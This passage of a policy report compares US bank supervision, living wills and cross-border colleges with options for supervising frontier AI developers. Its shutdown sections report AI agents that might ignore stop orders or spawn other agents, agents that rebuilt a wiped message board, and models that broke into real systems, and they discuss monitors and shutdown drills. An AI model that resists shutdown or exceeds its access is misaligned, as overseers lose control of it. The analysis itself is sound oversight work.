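| Foreign banks with at least $100 billion in US assets | 17 | 174 | 10 |
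| US firms with $10 billion to $100 billion | 98 | 154 | 1.6 |
| US firms with less than $10 billion | 3,316 | 1,007 | 0.3 |

The number of findings at US firms with less than $100 billion in assets fell during 2025 to roughly its level before the 2023 failures. The decline began before the October memo, as an earlier edition of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* showed a fall at these firms in the first half of the year. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* says it is unclear how much of the year's decline came from the new policy. Examiners may have anticipated what their new leaders wanted, or banks may have fixed more problems. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing every open safety-and-soundness finding, and it has since closed some and turned others into observations.

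By late 2026 the agencies were making the new approach more permanent. The OCC and FDIC issued their final rules on material financial risk in August (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). In October the Federal Reserve announced that it would reorganize supervision into five regions and raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Bowman had told Congress in June that low-risk banks were crossing the old thresholds merely by growing with the economy. That is a good reason to adjust thresholds for inflation, but Silicon Valley Bank crossed them because it nearly quadrupled in size in three years.

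### The argument over focus and capacity

Bowman says the changes make supervision safer. She told Congress that the review had found that many old MRAs concerned procedures or documents, not threats to a bank's soundness, and that others held banks to practices that suited only the largest and most complex firms (Bowman, 2026, *Supervision and regulation*). In a July speech, *Modernizing financial regulation*, she argued that "more findings do not equal better supervision", citing Silicon Valley Bank's dozens of open findings. In September, she said that early results from a newly commissioned report on the bank's failure supported new reporting practices for supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

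One part of the new principles would have made it easier to act against Silicon Valley Bank. Examiners can now treat a loss as significant harm if it would leave a bank less than well capitalized with its assets valued at market prices. By Tarullo's figures, Silicon Valley Bank's equity, with assets valued this way, was about minus $3 billion at the end of 2022. An examiner could have cited this without proving anything about the quality of the bank's managers, and would also have had a strong case for enforcement.

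Other parts would have made it harder. Under the new standard, many of the examiners' early criticisms of the bank's risk management would probably have been classed as observations. The bank also could not move its bonds quickly enough to borrow against them during the run, and examiners now have less scope to make a bank prepare for that. Bowman proposes giving banks credit in the liquidity rules for assets they have ready to pledge. This might work, but a bank that thinks a run is unlikely may not find the credit worth the trouble.

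Critics worry more about the loss of staff. The American Prospect's *Making Banking Supervision Suck Again* (2025) describes a pattern of "destroying capacity" across the bank regulators. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, says the government cut examination teams at the OCC and FDIC even though this saves it no money, since banks fund both agencies through fees and assessments.

The case for changing what examiners focus on is separate from the case for cutting staff. If examiners were spending too much time on paperwork, agency leaders could have had them spend it on interest-rate and liquidity risk instead. The best argument for cutting staff is that agencies had been examining the same banks twice. But if the Federal Reserve relies more on the OCC and FDIC just as those agencies lose examiners, some work may go undone without anyone having decided to drop it. The Dallas episode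 of the 1980s shows that lenders can take more risk when supervisors leave, although that office lost nearly all its staff, a far more drastic change than the current cuts.

### Why elections are only part of the explanation

Tarullo points out that Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow under leaders of both parties. Scheduled supervision hours fell under Quarles, but the memorandum that examiners never finished dates from August 2022, after Barr had taken over. The post of vice chair for supervision was empty for the nine months between Quarles and Barr, and examiners postponed the bank's governance rating during that time. A president who wanted stricter supervision could not deliver it quickly, partly because the Senate had not confirmed anyone to lead it.

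Enforcement figures also suggest that party control does not fully explain changes in strictness. *Study shows decade-long decline in federal enforcement activity* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study that found public citations by federal bank regulators had fallen steadily for a decade under both Democratic and Republican presidents. The New York Fed's supervision group also began shrinking after 2011, under Barack Obama. Public citations miss most of what examiners do, because matters requiring attention (MRAs) are secret, and fewer citations could also mean that banks were behaving better. Still, the decline suggests that memories of a crisis fade whichever party is in power.

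The shift since 2025 is larger than the earlier ones. Todd Baker of Columbia University told Schroeder that the usual swing between administrations had become "supercharged" because the White House had taken more control of the regulators. Large banks expect another swing and want written assurances that a future Federal Reserve won't turn ignored observations back into MRAs. Putting the changes into regulations would also make them harder to reverse, but would need a Federal Reserve Board vote. The October memo needed only a decision by Bowman and the supervision staff.

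Replacing the lost staff may take longer than reversing the memo. Jeremy Kress, a law professor at the University of Michigan, expects the changes to last, especially as experienced examiners leave. A future vice chair could restore the old standard for MRAs in a day, but would still need examiners who know how to apply it.

### What protects a supervisor from a president

Congress has tried to shield financial supervisors with fixed terms, limits on removal, independent funding and duties written into law. The limits on removal have lost most of their force. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's firing of Federal Trade Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, that Congress could not require the president to have a cause for firing a commissioner, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the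 Fed's Independence*. The decision overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected the leaders of independent agencies.

According to DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose heads the president could now dismiss without cause. Like the bank agencies, the commission supervises individual firms continuously. The ruling changed less at the OCC, because the president could already remove the Comptroller by giving reasons to the Senate.

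The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in *Trump v. Cook*, decided with *Slaughter*. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor, over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements, and the Court refused by five votes to four to let him do so while the lawsuit continued. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the ruling as narrow, because the Court based it on the failure to let Cook answer the accusation. A president who held a proper hearing might therefore be able to remove a governor.

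Even this exception gives supervision limited protection. A February 2025 executive order extended White House oversight to independent agencies, exempting the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but expressly covering its supervision of banks. Trump could also change how the Federal Reserve supervises without firing any governors, because Barr had stepped down as vice chair for supervision and the law lets the president choose a successor with the Senate's consent.

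Independent funding did not prevent the staff cuts either. The OCC can afford examiners because it collects fees and holds large reserves, but a hiring freeze can stop it from replacing those who leave. Statutory duties protect supervision somewhat better. Congress requires regular examinations, and the Federal Reserve still rates sound banks every 12 to 18 months. But Congress, as Tarullo notes, has never set the level of bank safety that supervision should achieve, so officials can carry out every required examination and still demand much less of banks.

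### How exposed an AI supervisor would be

Federal policy on AI has recently been less stable than bank supervision. An October 2023 order by Biden required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But in September 2026 he signed the White House Accord, under which developers agreed to outside audits.

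If Biden's order had also created an AI supervisor, revoking the order could have abolished the supervisor after less than 15 months. The later reversal happened under a single president, so a supervisor would need protection from more than changes of party. The Accord has the same weakness as the revoked order, because no law requires a later president to keep it or the companies to renew their promises.

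Conti-Brown and Werbach published their design for an AI agency a month before *Slaughter*, and they already assumed that the president could remove its leaders. After the ruling, Congress probably has to allow that. The Court had earlier called the Federal Reserve "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the first national banks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*. It would be hard to argue that a new AI agency belongs to that tradition.

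The other half of their design, expert staff with some protection from daily politics, would help against a president who wanted to punish an examiner over one company, but much less against leaders who wanted weaker supervision in general. Federal Reserve examiners could keep their jobs while their leaders changed what counted as a finding, reopened old findings and limited horizontal examinations. Leaders can also shrink a staff without firing anyone. If 10 of an agency's 100 examiners left each year during a three-year hiring freeze, 70 would remain.

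Complete protection would be undesirable anyway. *Experts Everywhere* argues that experts should advise the government's decision makers rather than make decisions themselves. This is a reasonable objection to staff whom no elected official could overrule, especially if those staff could mistakenly stop a company's work. The Wharton design partly addresses the objection by keeping staff under leaders who can be removed.

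Congress could let those leaders set policy while making it harder for them to weaken the agency unnoticed. It could require at least 15 examiners for each frontier developer and an examination before a developer uses any substantially more capable model internally. Leaders could still order superficial examinations, so they should also have to give public notice before changing the standard for findings. Congress could also require them to send written reasons to an inspector general and to members of both parties on the relevant congressional committees when they overrule examiners on a serious danger. One of Schroeder's sources said that Bowman's team had published its principles partly to make them last, because later officials would have to justify a change. Officials who wanted to weaken a published standard for AI examinations would face the same pressure.

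These protections matter more for AI because bank supervision has usually become strict again after a failure. An AI supervisor might not get a warning that does so little damage, and it would have less time to recover from neglect. If developers keep releasing new models every three or four months, they would release 12 to 16 in one presidential term. An examiner who left at the start of the term would know little about the systems in use at the end.

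A state supervisor could provide some protection against looser federal supervision. New York's AI office will answer to a governor, not the president, but it will start with few powers, and Congress could override the law that created it. If Congress passes a national law but lets states keep their own examiners, one election could not relax all supervision at once, though companies would have to answer some questions twice.

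## Plans for recovery, failure and shutdown

Even strict supervisors miss some problems, so regulators also make large banks plan for a crisis. A recovery plan says how a bank would save itself under severe stress. A resolution plan, often called a living will, says how it would be wound down if it failed. In 2023 these plans helped much less than regulators had hoped.

### What the two plans contain

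Until May 2026, the OCC expected large national banks to keep a recovery plan. The Federal Register notice that ended this requirement describes the plan's main parts: indicators of serious trouble, credible ways to restore the bank's finances, an assessment of how each would affect the business, and rules for when to take a problem to senior managers or the board.

Suppose a bank needs $40 billion in cash to survive a month of stress. Its plan might require the treasurer to alert the chief executive when cash falls below $50 billion, and the board to meet within a day when it falls below $44 billion. The board could then sell the credit card business for $6 billion, but if the sale took four months, it would not help in a run like the one at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). The plan would also need a way to raise cash overnight, such as borrowing against bonds already pledged to the central bank.

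A resolution plan assumes such measures have failed. It identifies the services that customers and other banks can't do without, the legal entities that provide them, and the cash each entity would need. A large bank may consist of hundreds of companies, and if its trading arm employs the people who maintain the payment software, closing that arm could stop customers' payments.

Large US banks file resolution plans under two sets of rules, as Travis Hill (2025), then the FDIC's acting chairman, explained in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*. A 2010 law requires the whole banking group to plan for an ordinary bankruptcy. Some groups plan for only the parent company to go bankrupt while its banks stay open. A separate FDIC rule requires the insured bank to plan for the FDIC to take it over and sell it.

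### The rejections of 2016

Regulators were dissatisfied with the largest banks' plans for years. In 2014 they told 11 banks that their plans fell far short but did not formally reject them, according to ThinkAdvisor's *5 Big Banks’ Living Wills Are Rejected by U.S. Regulators* (2016). In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected the plans of JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon (Federal Reserve, 2016). The agencies disagreed about the plans of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley (Grosshandler, Krimminger and colleagues, *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans*, 2016).

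The five banks had until October 1 to fix their "deficiencies", the weaknesses that made the plans unacceptable. They had until their next full plans in July 2017 to fix lesser weaknesses, called "shortcomings". A bank that missed the October deadline risked stricter requirements or limits on its growth and activities, and regulators could eventually have tried to break it up.

Four of the banks met the deadline. That December, the Federal Reserve (2016) announced that Wells Fargo had failed to fix two of its three deficiencies. The agencies barred it from setting up foreign banks or buying nonbank companies until it fixed them, and lifted the restrictions the following April. Supervisors were much firmer here than with SVB, perhaps because each bank had a specific list of faults, a public deadline and a known penalty.

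In May 2026 the agencies found no shortcomings in the resolution plans of the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign banks. Four of the US banks had fixed earlier weaknesses involving derivatives, according to RegReport's *Fed, FDIC say no shortcomings found in biggest banks’ 2025 resolution plans* (2026). The banks had had time to improve, but the agencies had also become less demanding. Moore & Van Allen's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not a Lower Bar* points out that the agencies no longer told banks how to refine their capabilities. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026) reports that Comptroller Jonathan Gould abstained from the FDIC's vote because he sees problems in the planning process itself.

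None of the eight has failed since the requirement began, so nobody knows whether their plans would work. Tarullo notes that in the 2008 crisis the government generally rescued large banks instead of letting them fail.

### How the plans fared in 2023

SVB filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC in December 2022, three months before it failed. The FDIC had not finished its initial review, which takes about four months. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), the plan did not list possible buyers for the whole bank or state how much cash the bank would need. The FDIC division that usually sells failed banks first got access to the plan on March 9, the day before SVB closed. Signature had not filed a plan because its first was not due until June.

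The FDIC had also expected much more warning. The Inspector General compared its planning timeline with what happened:

| Stage | FDIC's assumption | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the watch list | 270 days | 323 days | 345 days | None |
| Closer monitoring and early sale planning | 180 days | None | None | 48 days |
| Final preparation | 90 days | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days |

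The FDIC ran SVB and Signature as temporary "bridge banks" until it found buyers, which took 16 days for SVB and eight for Signature. Hill considers bridge banks costly because customers keep leaving while the FDIC looks for a buyer. The FDIC sold First Republic to JPMorgan Chase on the day the bank closed. First Republic's plan had been through more rounds of FDIC review than SVB's, but the FDIC also had weeks more warning, which may have helped more.

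One explanation for the poor preparation is that the FDIC suspended the filing requirement from November 2018 to January 2021. It also had too few planning staff, and its draft procedures still had 35 high-priority gaps. The American Banker opinion article *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness, not paperwork* argues that the FDIC was probably slow to review the plans partly because it collected too much information. That may be true, but SVB's plan lacked basic facts a buyer would want. Some preparation did help, since the FDIC had templates for the legal documents and could set up the bridge banks quickly.

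Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse in March 2023 but chose not to use it. The plan would have imposed losses on bondholders and turned much of the bank's debt into shares, a step called a bail-in. Instead, the government arranged a merger with UBS and backed it with public guarantees. Officials feared that resolving such a large bank during a panic would spread the panic. Credit Suisse also still met its capital requirements, but customers were losing confidence and withdrawing their money, and a bail-in might not have brought either back.

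Hill cites the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, for the view of US securities regulators that a bail-in would also have faced challenges under American law, because some bondholders were in the United States. A plan can therefore look complete and still depend on an untried legal step. The merger depended on a healthy rival able to buy the bank, and it left Switzerland with one even larger bank.

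### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) ended its recovery-plan requirement for banks on May 1, 2026. It argued that the plans were too speculative to help much in a real crisis and that managers should respond to events as they happen. It still expects banks to have plans for a cash shortage. Some commenters objected that a bank without a recovery plan might panic, and that the OCC had offered too little evidence.

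The 2023 failures don't settle this argument, because all three banks had state charters, so the OCC's requirement never applied to them. But the OCC had added a testing standard only in October 2024, so it had little time to learn whether tested plans worked better.

The FDIC has moved from strategy to practical information. In April 2025 it waived the requirements that banks analyze imaginary failures and plan around a bridge bank. It proposed a permanent change in June 2026, which Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) describes. The proposal would:

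- exempt 16 of the 48 banks the rule now covers;
- drop more than half of the required content, including the bank's own strategy and any account of its rehearsals;
- add a map of the bank's computer systems and the times each day when it stops processing payments;
- remove the test of whether a plan is credible, the enforcement provision and the public section.

A companion proposal would lower deposit insurance fees for banks that can either quickly fill an online "data room" with the information a buyer needs or give the FDIC direct access to that information. This is a sensible response to 2023, when the FDIC had a day or two to prepare a sale. It also tests a bank's ability to provide the information rather than how well the bank describes that ability. But without the credibility test and the enforcement provision, the FDIC would have less power to make an insured bank fix a weak plan.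 The agencies would keep the joint power over whole banking groups that the 2010 law gives them and that they used in 2016. The FDIC has also excused every covered bank from filing in 2027, according to Compliance Alliance.

Since 2016, banks with at least two million deposit accounts have had to build systems that can identify insured deposits within 24 hours of a failure. In November the FDIC proposed to take over this job too. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) describes the proposal as a bet that the FDIC's own systems can now do it. In 2024 the Inspector General found that the FDIC had not fully met its technology needs before the 2023 failures, so testing those systems on a large bank's records before it takes over would be prudent.

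### When an AI developer runs out of money

An AI developer could fail financially even without an accident, because it may promise to spend money before earning it. Anthropic, for example, has computing agreements worth up to $517 billion. An accident could also bankrupt a developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimated that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would make most AI start-ups insolvent, though the leading companies have since become much more valuable.

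Neither California's AI law nor the EU's AI Act requires a plan for insolvency. In the United States, a failed developer would go through ordinary bankruptcy, which aims mainly to recover money for creditors. The highest bidder for a model's weights might be a company with poor security or no intention of keeping the safeguards.

It may also be unclear what the company can sell. Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that AI assets often combine a company's own code and data with components that it licenses or that run on someone else's infrastructure. A buyer might get the weights but not the right to use everything needed to run them. Customers' data is a separate problem because, according to Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, a bankruptcy sale may not override privacy law. There are few precedents. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* identifies Builder.ai as the first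 prominent case of the current cycle, but that company sold app-building services and did not train frontier models.

The most urgent task would be to keep security and safeguards running. If the company stopped paying its cloud supplier, it could lose the computers that check users' requests for dangerous content. If it stopped paying its security staff, they could quickly leave for other jobs, and nobody would be protecting the weights. The FDIC faced a similar problem in 2023 and offered retention packages to thousands of bridge-bank employees. A developer's plan should include such offers for a much smaller group and set aside money for them that other creditors can't claim.

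Customers would need time to move to another supplier. A quick sale to a rival developer would protect them best, as the sale of First Republic protected its depositors, but it would leave even fewer companies developing frontier AI.

### When a developer has to stop a model

An insolvent developer needs to keep its essential services running, but a developer with a dangerous model may need to shut them down immediately. Developers should therefore write a separate plan for each emergency.

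Developers' safety frameworks cover the second emergency only loosely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the frameworks set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Their measures against loss of control were mostly research ideas. According to *We read every lab’s safety plan so you don’t have to* (2025), Anthropic was more specific than some, naming an officer and setting out a route to the board for high-risk cases. Anthropic has since dropped its commitments to pause.

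California's law requires large developers to publish how they would respond to a "critical safety incident" and to report any that occur to the state, normally within 15 days. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down. An earlier bill would have, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under the definition reproduced by Counsel Stack, loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. If a group of agents escaped without hurting anyone, the company might therefore argue that it had nothing to report. The EU's AI Act gives officials more power by letting the European Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

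Researchers have proposed more detailed preparation. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) treats full shutdown as one of several responses and warns that it could harm users, cost the developer money and put a cautious company behind its rivals. It suggests regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to offset these drawbacks. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter for emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) does the same, and defines an AI catastrophe as comparable in scale to a major natural disaster.

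What "stop" means depends on what the model is doing:

- *Training* is the easiest to halt. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so a pause wastes computing time but loses little progress.
- *A public model* may also be available through several cloud companies, and each must agree in advance to withdraw it on request. Customers may need an older model to fall back on, particularly if they are hospitals or run other essential services.
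- *Internal agents* are the hardest. The company has to cancel their passwords and cut their network connections, because an agent that merely receives an instruction to stop might ignore it or have already started another agent elsewhere.

The company must also check whether its monitors use the model it is withdrawing, because shutting that model down would turn them off too.

### A short example plan

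Take a hypothetical developer with $24 billion in cash that spends $2 billion a month more than it earns. Its plan might look like this, with all figures invented for illustration:

| Emergency | Trigger | Who acts | What that person or body must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Cash for 9 months or less | Chief financial officer | Tell the supervisor within two days, seek new funding and propose cuts |
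| Money | Cash for 6 months or less | Board | Cancel large training runs, fund the wind-down reserve and open a data room to approved buyers |
| Money | Cash for 3 months or less, with no sale agreed | Custodian chosen by the supervisor | Take control of the weights and pay security staff from the reserve |
| Dangerous model | An agent enters a system it has no permission to use | Safety engineer on duty | Stop that group of agents within 10 minutes, without asking anyone |
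| Dangerous model | The agents restart, or another group does the same | Head of security | Stop all internal agents and pause training within an hour |
| Dangerous model | The public model gives working help with a weapon | Chief safety officer | Move customers to an older, safer model within four hours |
| Dangerous model | Someone misses one of these deadlines | Supervisor | Order the shutdown directly |

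If security, monitoring and a limited service for essential customers cost $150 million a month, a six-month wind-down would need a reserve of $900 million. That is about two weeks of the company's losses, which it could afford at the six-month trigger but perhaps not three months later. The company's $12 billion in cash would last six months at its present loss of $2 billion a month, but only four if departing customers raised the loss to $3 billion a month.

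The engineer on duty needs the power to stop agents without approval because they can do a lot in the time it takes to find an executive. The engineer will sometimes stop harmless work, so the company should promise not to punish honest mistakes. *Who Can Say No?* cites Toyota's practice of letting any worker stop the production line without fear of punishment.

A government might also misuse the supervisor's power by treating an emergency as an excuse to interfere. Mehta proposes limited purposes, oversight boards and expiry dates for a government coordinator's power to demand reports. A power to order shutdowns would need safeguards at least as strong.

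### Drills and copied weights

*Who Can Say No?* calls a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Developers should therefore rehearse shutdowns with the supervisor watching, at a time the staff don't expect. A drill that stops 9,900 of 10,000 agents within ten minutes has still failed if the other 100 have the passwords to restart the rest. The test should also continue after everything appears to have stopped, because agents at OpenAI rebuilt their message board within days of engineers wiping it.

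Anthropic's published rules and a draft code from Microsoft AI both forbid models from resisting shutdown. The rule is good, but a shutdown drill should not depend on the model following it. A fast shutdown also helps only if someone notices the problem. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real systems only when it searched about 141,000 old test records, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth.

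The developer should keep a list of every copy of the weights, including backups and those on cloud suppliers' computers, much as a bank lists its legal entities. The list would help the developer shut down its own copies and might reveal that one was missing. Neither the list nor a drill would give the developer control over a copy that someone had stolen or downloaded.

After a model is stolen, the plan must focus on limiting the damage. It should name the person who will warn the government and the makers of vulnerable software, and set a deadline in hours for those warnings. It should also say when to keep the original model available. If thieves are using their copy to find software flaws, withdrawing the original could take it away from the people trying to fix those flaws without stopping the thieves.

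## Supervising firms that operate across borders

A government can have a good plan for a failing bank or a dangerous model but no authority over the part of the firm causing the problem, because that part is in another country. Bank supervisors have worked on this problem for half a century without creating a world supervisor. They divide responsibility for each cross-border bank between the home supervisor, in the country where the bank is based, and host supervisors in the other countries where it operates.

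### Branches and subsidiaries

The Basel Committee's *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), known as the Concordat, was the first agreement on how to supervise banks that operate across borders. Its weakness became obvious in 1982, when the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano collapsed. According to SUNS (1992), a news service on development, Italy moved the bank's business to a new company to protect Italian depositors, but disclaimed responsibility for the debts of the bank's subsidiaries in Luxembourg and Latin America.

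The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) revised the Concordat around two rules: no foreign operation should escape supervision, and the supervision should be adequate. The home supervisor watches the risks and capital of the whole group, wherever it does business, which is called consolidated supervision. Each host watches the operations on its own territory. How they share the work depends on the legal form of those operations:

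| | Can it absorb its losses? | Can it pay its debts on time? |
|---|---|---|
| Branch (legally part of the parent bank) | Mainly the home supervisor | Mainly the host, with the home supervisor watching the whole bank |
| Subsidiary (a separate local company) | Both | Mainly the host |

A branch fails when its parent fails, because they are the same company, but a subsidiary has its own capital, so it may survive its parent or be sold. The host country's supervisor therefore has more to supervise in a subsidiary, and more options in a crisis.

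The committee recommended that home and host supervisors tell each other immediately about serious problems. It also recommended that, if the home supervisor was inadequate, the host discourage the bank from operating in its country, forbid it to do so, or impose conditions. The committee had no means of enforcing these recommendations.

### The bank that nobody supervised as a whole

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company in Luxembourg, main subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and branches in more than 70 countries. Its managers ran it largely from London. *The Regulators*, part of a US Senate report on the bank, concludes that BCCI chose this structure to avoid regulation. BCCI also split its audit between two firms, so that neither saw all the accounts.

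Under the Concordat, Luxembourg was BCCI's home supervisor. But GAO's *International Banking* (1994) reports that 98% of the group's activities were outside Luxembourg's jurisdiction. In 1985 Luxembourg told the other supervisors that it could not do the job and suggested that BCCI set up a separate company in Britain, so that the Bank of England could take the lead. That did not happen, and in 1987 several supervisors instead formed a "College of Regulators" to share information. It first met in June 1988.

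The college did not make anyone responsible for the whole bank, and its members did not share everything they knew with other countries. In spring 1990 BCCI's auditors told the Bank of England about large losses and evidence of fraud. The Bank of England tried to keep BCCI open with money from BCCI's owners in Abu Dhabi. According to *The Regulators*, it also withheld information about BCCI's secret control of an American bank that the Federal Reserve had requested, which delayed a full US investigation by about eight months. It let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, where investigators later could not get the records.

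Supervisors finally closed BCCI on July 5, 1991. The Senate report gives much of the credit to Robert Morgenthau, a Manhattan prosecutor whose criminal investigation had forced them to act. New York's banking regulators had done better in the 1970s, when they turned BCCI away because it had no suitable main supervisor. They did not need proof of fraud to make that decision.

The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) turned some of the Concordat's principles into four firmer requirements:

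- A home supervisor with the practical ability to do so must supervise the whole group.
- Both home and host must consent before a bank opens an operation abroad.
- The home supervisor must be able to gather information from the bank's foreign operations.
- A host that finds any of these conditions unmet can restrict the bank or keep it out.

A host country may still admit a bank that is poorly supervised at home, but only if it supervises the local operation itself. Congress had already gone further in 1991 by requiring foreign banks to be under consolidated supervision at home before they could open US branches.

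Most of the supervisors and experts GAO interviewed opposed an international regulator with legal force. They thought it would threaten national sovereignty and produce agreements too vague to be useful. A Basel official thought a public blacklist would be too controversial. But officials knew of at least one "other BCCI" still in business and had quietly agreed to limit its expansion.

### What a college does

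Most large international banks now have a supervisory college, a standing group of their home and host supervisors. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026), the home supervisor chooses the members mainly by considering how much a country's operations matter to the bank and how much the bank matters to that country. A small "core" college often does the detailed work, while a "universal" college keeps a wider group informed. According to the guidance, members tend to share less as a college grows.

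Members of a supervisory college usually sign confidentiality agreements, which aren't legally binding. In a typical risk assessment, the home supervisor presents its view of the group, each host supervisor presents its view of the local operation, and the home supervisor then revises its assessment of the whole group. Members may also inspect the bank together. Outside the EU, a college generally can't make decisions, so each authority acts under its own powers.

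EU law goes further and sets a procedure for settling disputes between supervisors. Suppose a Swedish bank has a Czech subsidiary, and the Czech supervisor wants the subsidiary to hold more capital than the Swedish supervisor thinks necessary. Once the Swedish supervisor issues its risk report, the two have four months to reach a joint decision, which binds both. Within that time, either can refer the dispute to the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, which has one month to settle it. If they don't agree and neither refers the dispute, the Swedish supervisor decides for the group and the Czech supervisor for the subsidiary. The procedure guarantees a decision, but without a referral, the Czech supervisor can impose the higher requirement it wanted.

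Official reviews of supervisory colleges are mostly favorable. In the Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017), supervisors said they were sharing more information. But home supervisors were more satisfied than host supervisors, most of whom said they contributed little or nothing to discussions of crisis planning. Some supervisors hesitated to share confidential material because of real or perceived legal limits.

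The EBA's *Supervisory Convergence* (2026) found similar strengths and weaknesses in six colleges that the agency followed closely in 2025. Cooperation was good overall, but the home supervisor sometimes did most of the sharing and challenging, and some members received documents only shortly before a meeting. Discussions still covered the bank one company at a time, although a college is meant to look at the whole group. EBA (2025) had similarly found that colleges dealing with money laundering were effective for exchanging information but had yet to tackle problems across a group in a coordinated way.

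These reviews rely on supervisors' opinions of their own work or on observations by an agency whose job includes promoting supervisory colleges. They show that members talk to each other more than BCCI's supervisors did, but not whether members would keep talking when telling the truth might cost their own taxpayers money.

### When home and host want different things

The failure of Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three big banks, tested Europe's system of cross-border supervision in October 2008. Under the name Icesave, the bank had collected savings online from more than 300,000 people in Britain and about 125,000 in the Netherlands, together more than the population of Iceland. Because Icesave was a branch, Iceland was responsible for supervising the bank's solvency and insuring the deposits. European rules gave Britain and the Netherlands little power to keep Icesave out.

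When its banks collapsed in 2008, Iceland moved domestic deposits into new banks and left foreign deposits in the failed ones. Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, one of the failed banks. The British and Dutch governments paid Landsbanki's savers in their countries and asked Iceland for the money, but Icelandic voters twice rejected repayment deals. In 2013 the EFTA Court found that Iceland had not broken European law. Landsbanki's remaining assets eventually covered the claims.

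Landsbanki also owned a British subsidiary, Heritable Bank. It failed too, but Britain had full authority over it and moved its retail deposits to another bank within days. Better information-sharing would have given Britain more warning about Icesave, but Iceland still would not have had the money to protect foreign savers, because the three banks' assets were roughly ten times the size of its economy.

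Host countries want foreign banks to keep money where local authorities can reach it. Since 2016 the United States has required foreign banks with at least $50 billion in US assets outside their branches to put their US subsidiaries under a local holding company with its own capital. The EU later adopted a comparable rule for large foreign groups. US law already favored local creditors. According to the BIS, which hosts the Basel Committee, the United States uses a failed foreign branch's assets to pay local claims before sending anything to the liquidator in the bank's home country. Britain and Luxembourg instead treat the branch and the bank as a single entity.

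Locking up capital in each country can stop a banking group from moving it to where losses occur. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of spare capital and five host countries each require it to keep $2 billion locally. A $3 billion loss in one country could cause the subsidiary there to fail, even though the group has more than enough capital to cover it. Each host is still acting sensibly if it expects the others to hold on to their share in a crisis.

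### Home and host authorities for AI

The United States is home to most frontier developers, but no American authority supervises any of them as a whole. The laws in California and New York rely mainly on disclosure, and the federal testing center, CAISI, can't block a release. A host country that applied the 1992 standards to AI would have to conclude that these companies have no capable home supervisor. BCCI avoided having one by spreading itself across borders, whereas these companies lack one because Congress has not given any agency the job.

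The EU is the host with the strongest powers. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. After four months, it is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use these powers.

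Britain has expertise but little legal authority, and most other host countries have less of both. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading American models before their release, but only by agreement with the developers. The government created the institute without a statute, so a company that stopped cooperating would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the government.

The closest equivalent to a supervisory college for AI developers is an international network of AI institutes. Ten members, including the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan, formed it in November 2024, and in late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, whereas in a bank's college the officials who oversee that bank discuss its confidential records. The network could grow into something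 similar, perhaps with a separate group for each developer, but the United States would first need an official who had the developer's records and was allowed to share them.

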